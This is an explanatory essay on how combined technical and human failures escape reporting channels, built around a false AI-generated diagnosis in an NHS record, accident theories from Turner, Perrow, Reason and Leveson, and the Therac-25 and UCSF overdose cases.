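# Failures that no single reporting channel can see

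## Reporting channels and combined failures

Organisations whose failures can hurt people, such as hospitals, airlines and software companies, learn of those failures through reporting channels, the routes by which news of a failure reaches someone who can act on it. Examples include the incident forms that nurses fill in, complaints, software logs, security alerts and legal claims. Each channel collects the evidence its users can see. Staff describe what colleagues did, logs record what the software did, and complaints describe what happened to the person affected. This works tolerably when a failure has a single cause. It works less well for combined failures, which are harms that need at least two faults of different kinds, typically one technical and one human or organisational. Such failures are easy to imagine with AI tools that draft work for a person to check, because the tool can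 invent details and the person can lose track of what they are checking.

### A false diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he had never had the disease. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) traced the letter to an entry in his medical record marked as the work of "Annie AI". Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, reads the letters that hospitals send to general practices and proposes a summary, with medical codes, for staff to approve.

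The man had gone to hospital at about that time with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary left this out and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, "Health City".

A medical summariser, the staff member who checks such drafts, spotted the mistake. Matthew Noble, the doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the summariser lost concentration while correcting the draft and "inadvertently saved the original version". Nolan presumes that the false entry produced the invitation. He is probably right, because the official guidance *Diabetic eye screening*, updated in March 2026, describes an automatic system that searches practice records each month for everyone with a diabetes code and passes their details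 to the local screening service.

The man opened the letter late one evening, worried for a while, and then assumed it was an administrative error. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day. When the nurse questioned the diagnosis, he said he was not diabetic, and they found the summary in his notes.

Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a person reviews every document. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when the AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, because a reviewer can miss an error that the AI introduced. But "one-off" is a claim about frequency, and judging it requires knowing how many times the failure could have happened. Noble didn't give that number, and Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. The number is large. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) counted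 document tools in 197 practices in South East England alone, 93 of them using Anima's, and Anima's *See What Your Practice Is Missing in 60 Seconds* advertises more than a million documents saved to patient records in January 2026. If reviewers missed invented information in one document per hundred thousand, about ten such documents would have been saved that month.

### Words for what went wrong

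NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines an incident as anything unexpected or unintended, including an omission, that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Giving a patient a drug they are known to be allergic to is an incident whether or not they react.

A near miss is an incident that somebody caught, or that by luck did no harm. EMER, a register of incidents in emergency medicine, gives the example of staff who connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line and disconnect it before the infusion starts. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, also counts the case of a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives the drug and has no reaction, which EMER would file separately as a "no harm incident". The Center's wider definition suits combined failures better, because luck often prevents the second fault.

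The American standards body NQF defines an adverse event as unintended harm caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. One example is a patient falling ill from a transfusion of the wrong blood.

The London case is near the bottom of this scale. NHS England's guidance includes among its "prevented" incidents a patient who is invited for the wrong procedure and queries it before attending, which is almost exactly what happened. The harm was an evening's worry and a false record. If the nurse had not asked, a heart condition the patient did not have would have stayed in the notes for the next doctor to read.

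Two further terms describe how supervising machines affects people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a clerk who would once have read a hospital letter line by line approves its AI summary after a glance. Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings among people who receive many, most of them unimportant. For example, a nurse whose monitors have sounded all night for loose sensors responds more slowly to an important alarm. Experimenters have measured both effects, but neither fits the London summariser, who distrusted the draft and began correcting it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service managers about tools that listen to consultations, asks boards to consider automation bias. Training against that bias would have done little to help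 the summariser, who had already found the error.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes an agent that listens to a consultation, saves the transcript to the patient's record without review, works out which tests should follow and orders them. Annie, by Noble's account, only makes suggestions, but in its product announcement, Anima (2024) had already promised automated workflows that would check incoming blood results and, if they were abnormal, text the patient to book an appointment. An agent that files its own summaries removes both the step at which the London summariser slipped and the one person who knew, at the time, that the draft was wrong.

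### What each channel would have logged

If the London case left any entries in these channels, nobody has published them. Each channel's rules and usual practices still allow a fair guess at what it would have recorded.

Anima's software log probably recorded a success, because a letter arrived, the tool proposed a summary, and a member of staff saved it. If the software keeps abandoned edits, the log also contained traces of a correction that someone began and lost, but an engineer would have to know to look for them. The supplier could also learn of the problem more slowly from an incident report, but only if the practice thinks the software is worth mentioning. English standards for health software require makers and users to keep a hazard log, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* adds a log of safety incidents and tells practices to raise incidents with the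 manufacturer, the responsible commissioner and the national reporting service.

The practice's incident report would have gone to that national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. According to NHS England's *Record a patient safety event*, staff in small organisations such as general practices enter events there directly, and members of the public can report too. The form has a field for the level of harm and a free-text box for what happened and how it came to light. Staff at the practice knew about the lost concentration and the wrong version, but it is unclear whether they would also have described the non-existent hospital. Noble's summary of the case suggests the heading they would have chosen. They might not have filed a report, since NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)* describes the service as largely voluntary and warns that its figures count recorded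 events, not actual ones.

A complaint from the patient would have made up for likely weaknesses in the practice's report. He had requested and read his full record, so he could list the false diagnoses and point to the label naming Annie. But he could not have known that a summariser had noticed the error and then saved the wrong file.

The regulator's channel is the Yellow Card scheme, which began as a way to report side effects of medicines and now takes reports on software. Anima had registered Annie as a Class I device, the low-risk category, so a report would have been appropriate. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* said in summer 2025 that the MHRA wanted reports of every suspected inaccuracy in an AI tool. A search of the MHRA's database had found no adverse incident reports about AI scribes, the tools that write up consultations. Annie summarises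 letters, so the search doesn't show whether anyone reported the London case. It does show how little was being reported about scribes, which NHS England's regional survey that year confirmed in 222 practices.

One doctor's comment under the Pulse article helps explain the lack of reports. Dylan Summers wrote that he would not report himself for an error he noticed on rereading his own first draft, and asked why an AI draft should be different. The difference is that an invented diagnosis in an AI draft may come from a defect present in every practice that runs the same software. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), which summarises 761 responses, points to two further causes: health professionals blamed workload for under-reporting in general, and some respondents did not know that Yellow Card covers AI devices.

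The regulator may now hear of fewer such failures. Under its July 2026 guidance, voice tools that only summarise a consultation, or suggest codes for a clinician to review, are not medical devices. The guidance does not deal with letter readers such as Annie, but they do similar tasks. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that risks would become harder to identify and that clinicians and hospital trusts would bear more of the responsibility for inaccurate documents. If the college is right, events like the London one will be described as "human error" by default, because the regulator, which is best placed to ask about the tool, will hear of fewer of them.

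The case could also have surfaced at the screening service. Once the practice deleted the diabetes code, the man would have dropped out of the next monthly extract, and the service would have seen him as "missing". Under the guidance, services should ask the practice why, and a code entered in error is listed as one possible reason. The service would then have learned that the diagnosis was false, but not how it got into his record.

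### What makes a failure combined

A failure is combined if removing any one of its faults would have prevented the harm. Annie's summary of the tonsillitis letter included an invented diabetes diagnosis, and the summariser saved that version instead of the corrected one. Avoiding either fault would have prevented the harm, but different people are able to fix each one. Anima can work on the inventions, while the practice decides how often it interrupts its summarisers.

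Under-reporting, where nobody hears about an event, is a separate problem that affects simple failures as much as combined ones. More reports would fix it, but a combined failure may still go unnoticed. If every practice in England reported every wrong version its staff had saved, the national service would have a complete count of saving errors and still know nothing about the drafts.

In a chain, one fault causes the next, so an investigator can start at any link and trace it back to the one before. The later part of the London case was a chain, in which a false code led to a place on the monthly extract and the extract led to a letter. The two faults at the start were not connected in this way. Annie did not invent a hospital because the summariser was distracted, and so far as anyone has said, the invention did not cause the distraction. An investigator who works backwards from the distraction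 will find a cause such as a noisy office or a ringing telephone, and will not reach the software.

A combined failure also differs from a single cause that disables several safeguards. When a power cut stops both a patient monitor and the alarm that should warn that the monitor has stopped, both safeguards fail, but there is only one problem to find and fix. Reports from different channels will tend to point towards it. In a combined failure, repairing one fault prevents that particular harm but leaves the other fault in place, where it could combine with a different fault and cause harm again.

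Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. Reviewers may become less careful when a tool is nearly always right, and they have more chances to make a mistake in correcting it when it is often wrong. Either way, the technical fault makes the human one more likely without strictly causing it, which seems to be what the NHS employee meant by "fairly inevitable". These cases still count as combined failures because the harm requires both faults and a record of one leaves out the other.

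### Three ways to miss a combined failure

A combined failure can go unnoticed because nobody records it (unrecorded), because somebody records it under only one cause (half-recorded), or because both halves are on record but nobody links them (unlinked).

Some failures go unrecorded because nobody notices them. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan said that many elderly or less literate patients might never know that anything was wrong. The London case came to light through a well-timed blood test and a patient who asked for his full record and talked to a journalist. Near misses go unrecorded even more easily. When a reviewer catches an invented diagnosis and deletes it, no patient is injured and, on Summers's reasoning, there is nothing to report. Yet these deletions are the best evidence of how often the technical fault occurs. Hospital researchers estimate how much a channel misses by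 searching a sample of patient records for harms and calculating the channel's capture rate, the share of those harms it recorded.

The half-recorded failure is harder to detect because the record exists and is true. "Human error" accurately describes what the summariser did. Somebody who later counts causes across a thousand such reports will count this one as human error and not as a software fault, and will conclude that staff need training. Conversely, a supplier that files the event as a false output may improve its model and never learn that reviewers work amid interruptions. More reports of the same sort only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain. Searching patient records helps less here than with unrecorded failures, since a patient's notes seldom explain why a staff member looked away.

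As an example of an unlinked failure, suppose that Anima's log had flagged a hospital address that does not exist, and that the practice had reported a wrongly saved document on the same afternoon. Each entry would be correct, but neither would stand out alone. Someone would have to link them, which means matching records from different channels that concern the same event. Linkage requires something the records share, such as a document number or a patient number with a time, and a person with permission to see both. Many respondents to the MHRA's call for evidence wanted a central national system for AI incidents. That would be pooling, which puts reports into one collection, but two pooled reports of the same event can remain under different headings for years. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the head of England's health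 safety investigator observed that managing the safety of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". This helps explain why nobody matches the records.

Different channels can miss the same event in different ways. The regulator may have had no record of the London case, and the practice may have had only a partial one. If Anima's log held anything useful, it was not linked to other records. The order in which an organisation fixes these gaps matters because only existing records can be linked.

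## Why a harm with two causes is hard to see from one side

After a disaster, investigators often find that someone already had each piece of the evidence. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about why nobody put the pieces together and whether anyone could have. The four theories that matter most for reporting channels come from the sociologists Barry Turner and Charles Perrow, the psychologist James Reason and the engineer Nancy Leveson. They differ on whether an organisation worried about combined failures should collect more reports, link the ones it has, or change the system so that less depends on reports.

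### Information in separate hands

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters. The disasters had several features in common, including rigid beliefs about where danger lay, decoy problems that drew attention away from larger ones, and complaints from outsiders that the organisation ignored. Turner placed these features in an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. A further event, perhaps a minor one, then sets off the disaster.

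Turner called this scattering of evidence "variable disjunction of information". *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes the definition from his 1978 book, in which several parties handling one problem cannot all get the same information about it and so interpret it differently. In the London case, Anima was in a position to know how often its tool invented hospitals, and the practice knew that the summariser had lost concentration, but those two facts could stay separate without anyone being careless.

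Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, sets out the four kinds of missing information that Turner distinguished:

- Nobody knows the fact.
- Somebody knows it without grasping its importance.
- Somebody knows it, but nobody combines it with other facts in time.
- The fact is available, but people's way of thinking has no place for it.

Tombs thought that organisations could do little in the short term about facts that nobody knew or had a place for, but much more about facts that somebody underrated or nobody combined. An unlinked failure is a clear case of facts that nobody combined. A half-recorded failure is closer to a fact that nobody had a place for, because a form for recording which person made the mistake has no box for the software.

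Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in July 1988. Its operators should have learned at the evening handover that colleagues had removed a relief valve from one of the pumps, but they did not. Tombs wrote before the public inquiry had reported and relied partly on newspapers, so some of his details are provisional. But he made a point that Turner had not developed, which is that many of the earlier warnings came from workers and trade unions, whom managers distrusted. Linking two records achieves little if the reader already distrusts one of the sources.

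According to Turner's theory, the warnings exist before the disaster, so reporting can help a lot by bringing them together. They may be in unexpected places. The *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), from the risk centre at the London School of Economics, mentions that undertakers can notice an unusual pattern of deaths before government departments do.

The theory's weakness is how Turner chose his cases. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes Perrow's complaint that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed". Organisations that never had a disaster may have had just as many scattered warnings. Without a comparison to those organisations, Turner's cases show that warnings came before disasters, but not how often such warnings occur without a disaster following.

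### Small failures that interact

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and was much less hopeful. He accepted that most accidents in risky systems follow from one major failure that someone could have prevented. But he found that a substantial minority came from two or more small failures that interacted in a way nobody expected. He called these "system accidents", or "normal accidents", because he thought certain systems were bound to produce them.

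Such systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a dam, where the failure of one component brings down others, with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher is absent, somebody else can take the class.

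Having a person check an AI draft loosens the coupling, because the draft isn't used until the person approves it. An agent that acts without review removes that delay.

Perrow's theory implies that more reporting would help little with system accidents, and his remedy for the most dangerous systems was not to build them. Each small failure looks trivial when it happens, and its importance becomes clear only after it has combined with another. A channel that captured them all would hold thousands of trivial entries, with nothing to show which two would combine to cause an accident.

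Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy was the only engineering remedy Perrow considered, and he was right that backups add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts or add interlocks, without having to predict every accident.

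Perrow later narrowed the claim. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, he attributed the "vast majority" of disasters to organisational and cultural causes and only a few to system accidents. That brings him closer to Turner, although he wrote that the two of them had "not much in common". The 1997 edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, objected that complexity and coupling are hard to apply and probably overlap. If analysts can't measure the two properties in advance, they can't tell whether a particular use of AI belongs to the small class in which reports are nearly useless, and this makes it hard to decide how much to spend on reporting.

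### Layers with holes

Reason (1990) concluded in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge ferry and other disasters each had several causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". This is close to the definition of a combined failure, except that Reason did not require the causes to be of different kinds.

James Reason separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors by front-line workers, such as pilots and nurses, that take effect at once. Latent failures are earlier decisions by designers and managers that can lie dormant for years. Reason supported the distinction with figures from the American nuclear industry, whose analysts found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events, a little over two per event. Operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes.

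Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) illustrated the theory by comparing an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. In this model, an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

The most useful part of the 1990 paper for reporting is its account of four feedback loops. Nearly every organisation has a loop for reports of accidents and injuries, but Reason thought these reports usually supplied too little information, too late. A second loop, audits of unsafe acts, tends to reach only supervisors. The other two would carry news of latent failures, such as understaffing or poor training, but organisations rarely have these loops. A report that the London summariser saved the wrong file would belong in the accident loop, while a record of how often the practice interrupts its summarisers would belong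 in one of the missing loops.

Reason was more hopeful than Perrow because latent failures exist before the accident, so people can look for them. He cited a comparison of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. A good safety information system distinguished the safe companies better than any other factor except senior managers' concern for safety.

### A million AI drafts

A worked example shows how much each side of a two-layer defence can see. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000,000 drafts a year, 1% of them contain a serious error, and a person reviews every draft. Reviewers are tired 5% of the time, whether or not the draft contains an error. They miss 60% of errors when tired and 2% when alert. Every missed error harms somebody. These numbers are illustrative, though experimenters have measured real miss rates.

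| | Reviews | Drafts with an error | Harms | Harms as a share of errors | Harms as a share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer tired | 50,000 | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Reviewer alert | 950,000 | 9,500 | 190 | 2% | 0.02% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 490 | 4.9% | 0.049% |

The software team knows which drafts were wrong but not who was tired. It sees that 490 of 10,000 errors, or 4.9%, get past review, and may reasonably conclude that human review works well and that its time is best spent improving the model.

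The staffing team knows who was tired but not which drafts contained errors. It sees harm in 0.6% of reviews by tired people and, if it makes the comparison, will notice that this is thirty times the rate for alert reviewers. But 99% of the drafts the tired reviewers checked contained no error, so the low figure mostly reflects the quality of the drafts and hides how badly tired people review. If the next version of the tool made errors in 5% of drafts, the staffing team's figure would rise to 3%, and the team would look for a cause among its staff.

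Only a table that joins the two sets of records shows the 60%. The same table also reveals a remedy that takes less work. Halving the tool's errors would leave 245 harms. Sending the 50,000 drafts that tired people reviewed to an alert colleague would leave about 196, with a twentieth of the work of checking everything twice.

Suppose that people report 2% of the harms. That leaves about ten reports for the year, six of them involving a tired reviewer. If the drafts are spread over a few hundred practices, hardly any practice will see more than one report. Somebody who had all the reports, knew from each whether the reviewer was tired, and knew that tired people do only 5% of reviews would find six out of ten striking and could test the pattern statistically, but a form marked "human error" provides none of that information.

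### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

One way to strengthen the defence is to have a second person review every draft. Each reviewer misses 4.9% of errors on average, so the pair should miss 0.24% (0.049 × 0.049), or 24 of the 10,000 errors.

That calculation assumes that the reviewers fail independently, so that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely. Suppose instead that they work the same shifts and get tired together. The pair misses 36% (60% of 60%) of the 500 errors that arrive when both are tired, which is 180, and about 4 of the 9,500 that arrive when both are alert. The total is 184, nearly eight times the estimate.

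In general, if two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the miss rates keeps the first term and drops the second. In the example, the correlation r is only about 0.34, yet the dropped term accounts for most of the harm. If r were 1, both reviewers would always miss the same errors, and the second reviewer would add nothing. Testing each reviewer separately would give a miss rate of 4.9% in each of these cases, so records that cover one reviewer at a time cannot reveal the correlation.

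The same problem arises if the tool makes more mistakes when reviewers are tired. Suppose a busy winter brings longer and messier letters, so that the tool is wrong in 10% of the drafts that tired people review, while its overall error rate stays at 1%. Then half of the 10,000 errors reach tired reviewers. With one reviewer per draft, harms rise from 490 to 3,100, although the tool's overall error rate and the amount of tiredness have not changed.

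Real safeguards sometimes fail together. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after mechanics fitted new oil plugs without the sealing rings. Having three engines protected the aircraft against random breakdowns, but not against a maintenance mistake repeated on each one. They add that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger rested partly on confidence in a backup seal, which failed when the main seal did.

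Reason did not think that the holes in the Swiss cheese model line up by bad luck, though pictures of it can suggest this. He wrote that latent conditions can provoke errors, as understaffing can, and can also leave lasting gaps in the defences, which gives a reason to expect holes in different slices to appear together. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, goes further and adopts the engineer Jens Rasmussen's view that major accidents often follow a gradual drift towards danger under pressure to cut costs, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. Turner had already called it most unlikely that random events alone could produce a large disaster. These arguments rest on cases and don't show how strong the correlation between failures usually is, but they are a good reason not to assume that it is zero.

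### Accidents in which no component fails

Turner, Perrow and Reason mostly wrote about things that go wrong, while Leveson, in 2004, concentrated on accidents in which every part does what its designers asked of it. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The plant's engineers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were.

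One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though the programmers had followed their instructions exactly and the software ran as written.

Before the discharge, people asked to report what had failed would have had little to say. The software log would have shown a correct response to a low-oil signal. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which managers and regulators set limits on a system's behaviour and need feedback on whether those limits hold. She quotes a principle of systems theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The missing limit in the reactor was that water must flow whenever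 catalyst does, and nobody was measuring whether that limit held.

Many of these accidents happen where two groups share responsibility. Leveson cites Jacques Leplat's study of the steel industry, which found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked on the same thing, although such areas made up a small part of the plant. In one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Both departments presumably knew about the signal, but they had not agreed on who was responsible for it.

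Leveson also borrows Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes and another part that depends on it does not. The Ariane 5 rocket, for instance, flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's guidance software.

### When neither side can see anything

Asynchronous evolution can produce a harm that is harder to trace than anything in the example of the million drafts. Suppose that clinics are changing the unit in which they record the dose of a drug, and that the AI agents that write their prescriptions are changing too. Half the agents and half the clinics have moved to the new unit, and which agent serves which clinic is a matter of chance. The agent sends a bare number, and the clinic's software reads it in whatever unit the clinic uses. The patient gets the wrong dose, and comes to harm, when exactly one side has moved. For 1,000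 patients the results would be:

| Agent's unit | Clinic's unit | Patients | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 250 | 0 |
| Old | New | 250 | 250 |
| New | Old | 250 | 250 |
| New | New | 250 | 0 |

The agents' supplier checks whether its update is to blame. It finds that 250 of the 500 patients with updated agents came to harm, as did 250 of the 500 with old ones, and concludes that the update makes no difference. The clinics compare those that have changed units with those that have not, get the same figures, and reach the same conclusion about their own change. Both have done the analysis correctly, yet anyone who knows both the agent's unit and the clinic's unit can predict every harm.

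Information theory has a measure for this. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Whether a patient comes to harm is such a question here, so there is one bit to learn. The mutual information between a fact and the harm, written I(fact; harm), is the amount by which learning the fact reduces that uncertainty:

- I(agent's unit; harm) = 0 bits, because the chance of harm is one half before and after learning the unit.
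- I(clinic's unit; harm) = 0 bits, for the same reason.
- I(both units; harm) = 1 bit, because no uncertainty remains.

Synergy, in its simplest definition, is the information that two facts give together minus what each gives alone. Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the most it could be. (The result can also be negative, when two facts largely repeat each other.)

The dose example is a stronger case than the million drafts because extra reports from one side do not help. The software and staffing teams each had a weak signal, which they could have measured more precisely with more data, but the supplier could study ten million patients and still have zero bits of information.

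However, the pattern disappears completely for both sides only while both changeovers are at the halfway point. If 90% of the clinics had moved, the supplier would find harm among 10% of patients with updated agents and 90% of patients with old ones. It would blame the old version, and would be right in nine clinics out of ten. Less extreme cases are probably more common, where each side sees a faint pattern that has an innocent explanation.

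Neither the agent nor the clinic is faulty by its own standards, so "fault" in the definition of a combined failure must also include an assumption that was correct until somebody else changed something.

The example also shows how Leveson differs from the others. Perrow might have counted such a mismatch among the accidents that nobody can foresee. Leveson would have engineers require every number to carry its unit, which prevents all mismatches of this kind, whether or not anyone has predicted this one. Such a rule is better than any reporting system when engineers know that the boundary exists. If they don't, they depend on feedback, and her theory changes what that feedback should contain. Channels would have to record which version and settings each side was using even when nothing had gone wrong, because a log of failures would omit those details.

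### The channel that records the injury

A serious objection is that the harm from a combined failure usually reaches some channel, whatever its causes, because somebody treats the patient, takes the complaint or pays the claim. An organisation could therefore start from each injury and work back to its causes.

In the dose example, this would succeed if the injury record included both units. Each of the 500 records would show a mismatch, and a reader would probably see the pattern within the first dozen. But a hospital that treats an overdose records the drug, the dose and the patient's condition. It has no reason to ask which unit the prescribing software assumed, and may have no way to find out. Its records would count every harm without showing the combination that caused it.

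Even investigators who have every fact can disagree about which ones to call causes. In 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, turned towards mountains and crashed. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed R into the flight computer, where R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including a pilot who did not check the new course, charts that labelled Rozo differently from the computer, inadequate training by the airline, and the absence of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, and she suggests that the explanation a person chooses may reveal more about that person than about the accident.

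Leveson keeps all seven, and she shows that a patient investigator can do so by starting from the injury. The objection is therefore right about accidents that are investigated patiently, but few are. Governments investigate airliner crashes for months, while nobody would do the same for a letter that worried a healthy man for an evening.

Injury records also omit near misses. In the example of the million drafts, the near misses are the 9,510 errors that reviewers caught, including 200 they caught while tired.

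## Investigations of single accidents

Most harms are recorded on a short form under a category heading. For a few, investigators collect facts from every person and machine involved, which shows where each fact was before the investigation. Two hospital accidents and a set of incidents in AI testing are documented well enough to reconstruct in this way.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave six people massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada, according to a lecture by the computer scientist Feitelson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993), reconstructs the events from public documents. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*,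 nobody officially investigated the accidents, so AECL's software development process is only partly known.

The Therac-25 had two modes. In one, it treated the patient with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread out. In the other, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in the way. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied almost entirely on software. Yet the first safety analysis left the software out, as Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out, and when problems began, the investigators looked only at the hardware.

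In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept its X-ray settings and fired the strong beam with no target in place. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code she did not understand, along with a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see the patient.

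Pressing that key was routine. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days there were about forty dose-rate stops, nearly all of them harmless. Alarm fatigue develops from frequent harmless stops like these. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL was in touch with all the hospitals, which were not in touch with one another. It had known since the summer of 1985 of a suspected overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault there and suspected a switch. In early 1986 the company told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that it knew of no similar cases. When the physicist in Tyler asked about other overdoses that March, AECL staff said they knew of none.

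Three weeks later a second patient in Tyler received an overdose, and the console again displayed "Malfunction 54". This time the physicist and the operator repeated the treatment together at the console until they could produce the message at will. The operator remembered what she had typed, and the physicist could measure the dose. AECL's engineers could reproduce the fault only after the physicist told them that the typing had to be fast.

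| Fact | Who held it | Channel | When somebody joined it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick corrections came before the malfunction | The operator in Tyler | Her memory | April 1986, at the console |
| Patients had burns | Patients and their doctors | Complaints, medical notes, a lawsuit | Over several months in 1986 |
| Other hospitals suspected overdoses | AECL | Calls and letters from hospitals | 1986, after the Tyler accidents |
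| The same fault existed in the older model | A physicist in Chicago | Blown fuses | 1986, after news of Tyler |

The last row concerns near misses in Chicago, where students who edited their entries in unusual ways kept blowing the fuses on a Therac-20. The fuses cut off the beam before it could hurt anybody, so the blown fuses looked like a maintenance nuisance rather than evidence of a dangerous software fault.

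The Tyler accident is less clearly a combined failure than it seems. Typing quickly is not a fault, and the operator's habit of proceeding made the accident worse but did not start it, because the first burst of radiation came before she ignored any message. The organisational fault did more damage across the series, because AECL's assurances kept the machines in use. Linking the cases might not have identified the coding error, but hospitals would have stopped believing that an overdose was impossible. That would have mattered in January 1987, when a different software fault caused an overdose that later proved fatal to a second patient in Yakima. That fault occurred when a counter returned to zero, as it did on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check.

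Coding errors are also an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner wrote that most of these accidents come from errors in the requirements, as with the chemical reactor whose software did exactly what the engineers had specified.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in the children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He should have received one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, who led the university's division of hospital medicine, put the case at the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor* and told UCSF (2015) that it happened in "a completely wired environment".

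The trouble began with a correction. As The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* recounts, a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the box for the unit was set by default to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Garcia weighed about 38.5 kg, so the computer worked out

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets.

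With that mistake, the number of tablets always equals the patient's weight in kilograms.

The computer warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the dose, and both dismissed the warning. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports that clinicians at the hospital often dismissed such warnings. The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, installed in 2010, which packed all the tablets as a single dose. The blog Rough Type, which quotes Wachter's description of the robot, argues that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

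Brooke Levitt, the nurse, did notice. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) describes how she thought of asking the head nurse but saw that her colleague was busy, so she scanned the barcode on the first packet instead. The scanner confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. After midnight he complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a seizure, but recovered.

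| Fact | Who held it | Channel | When somebody joined it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended dose was one tablet | The doctor and the pharmacist | Messages between them | After the boy fell ill |
| The order was for 160 mg per kilogram | Anyone who read the unit | Order screen and dose warnings | After the boy fell ill |
| The dose filled half a cup | The nurse | None, since she asked nobody | After the boy fell ill |
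| The boy felt numb and was tingling | The patient | Complaint at the bedside | Early on 27 July 2013 |

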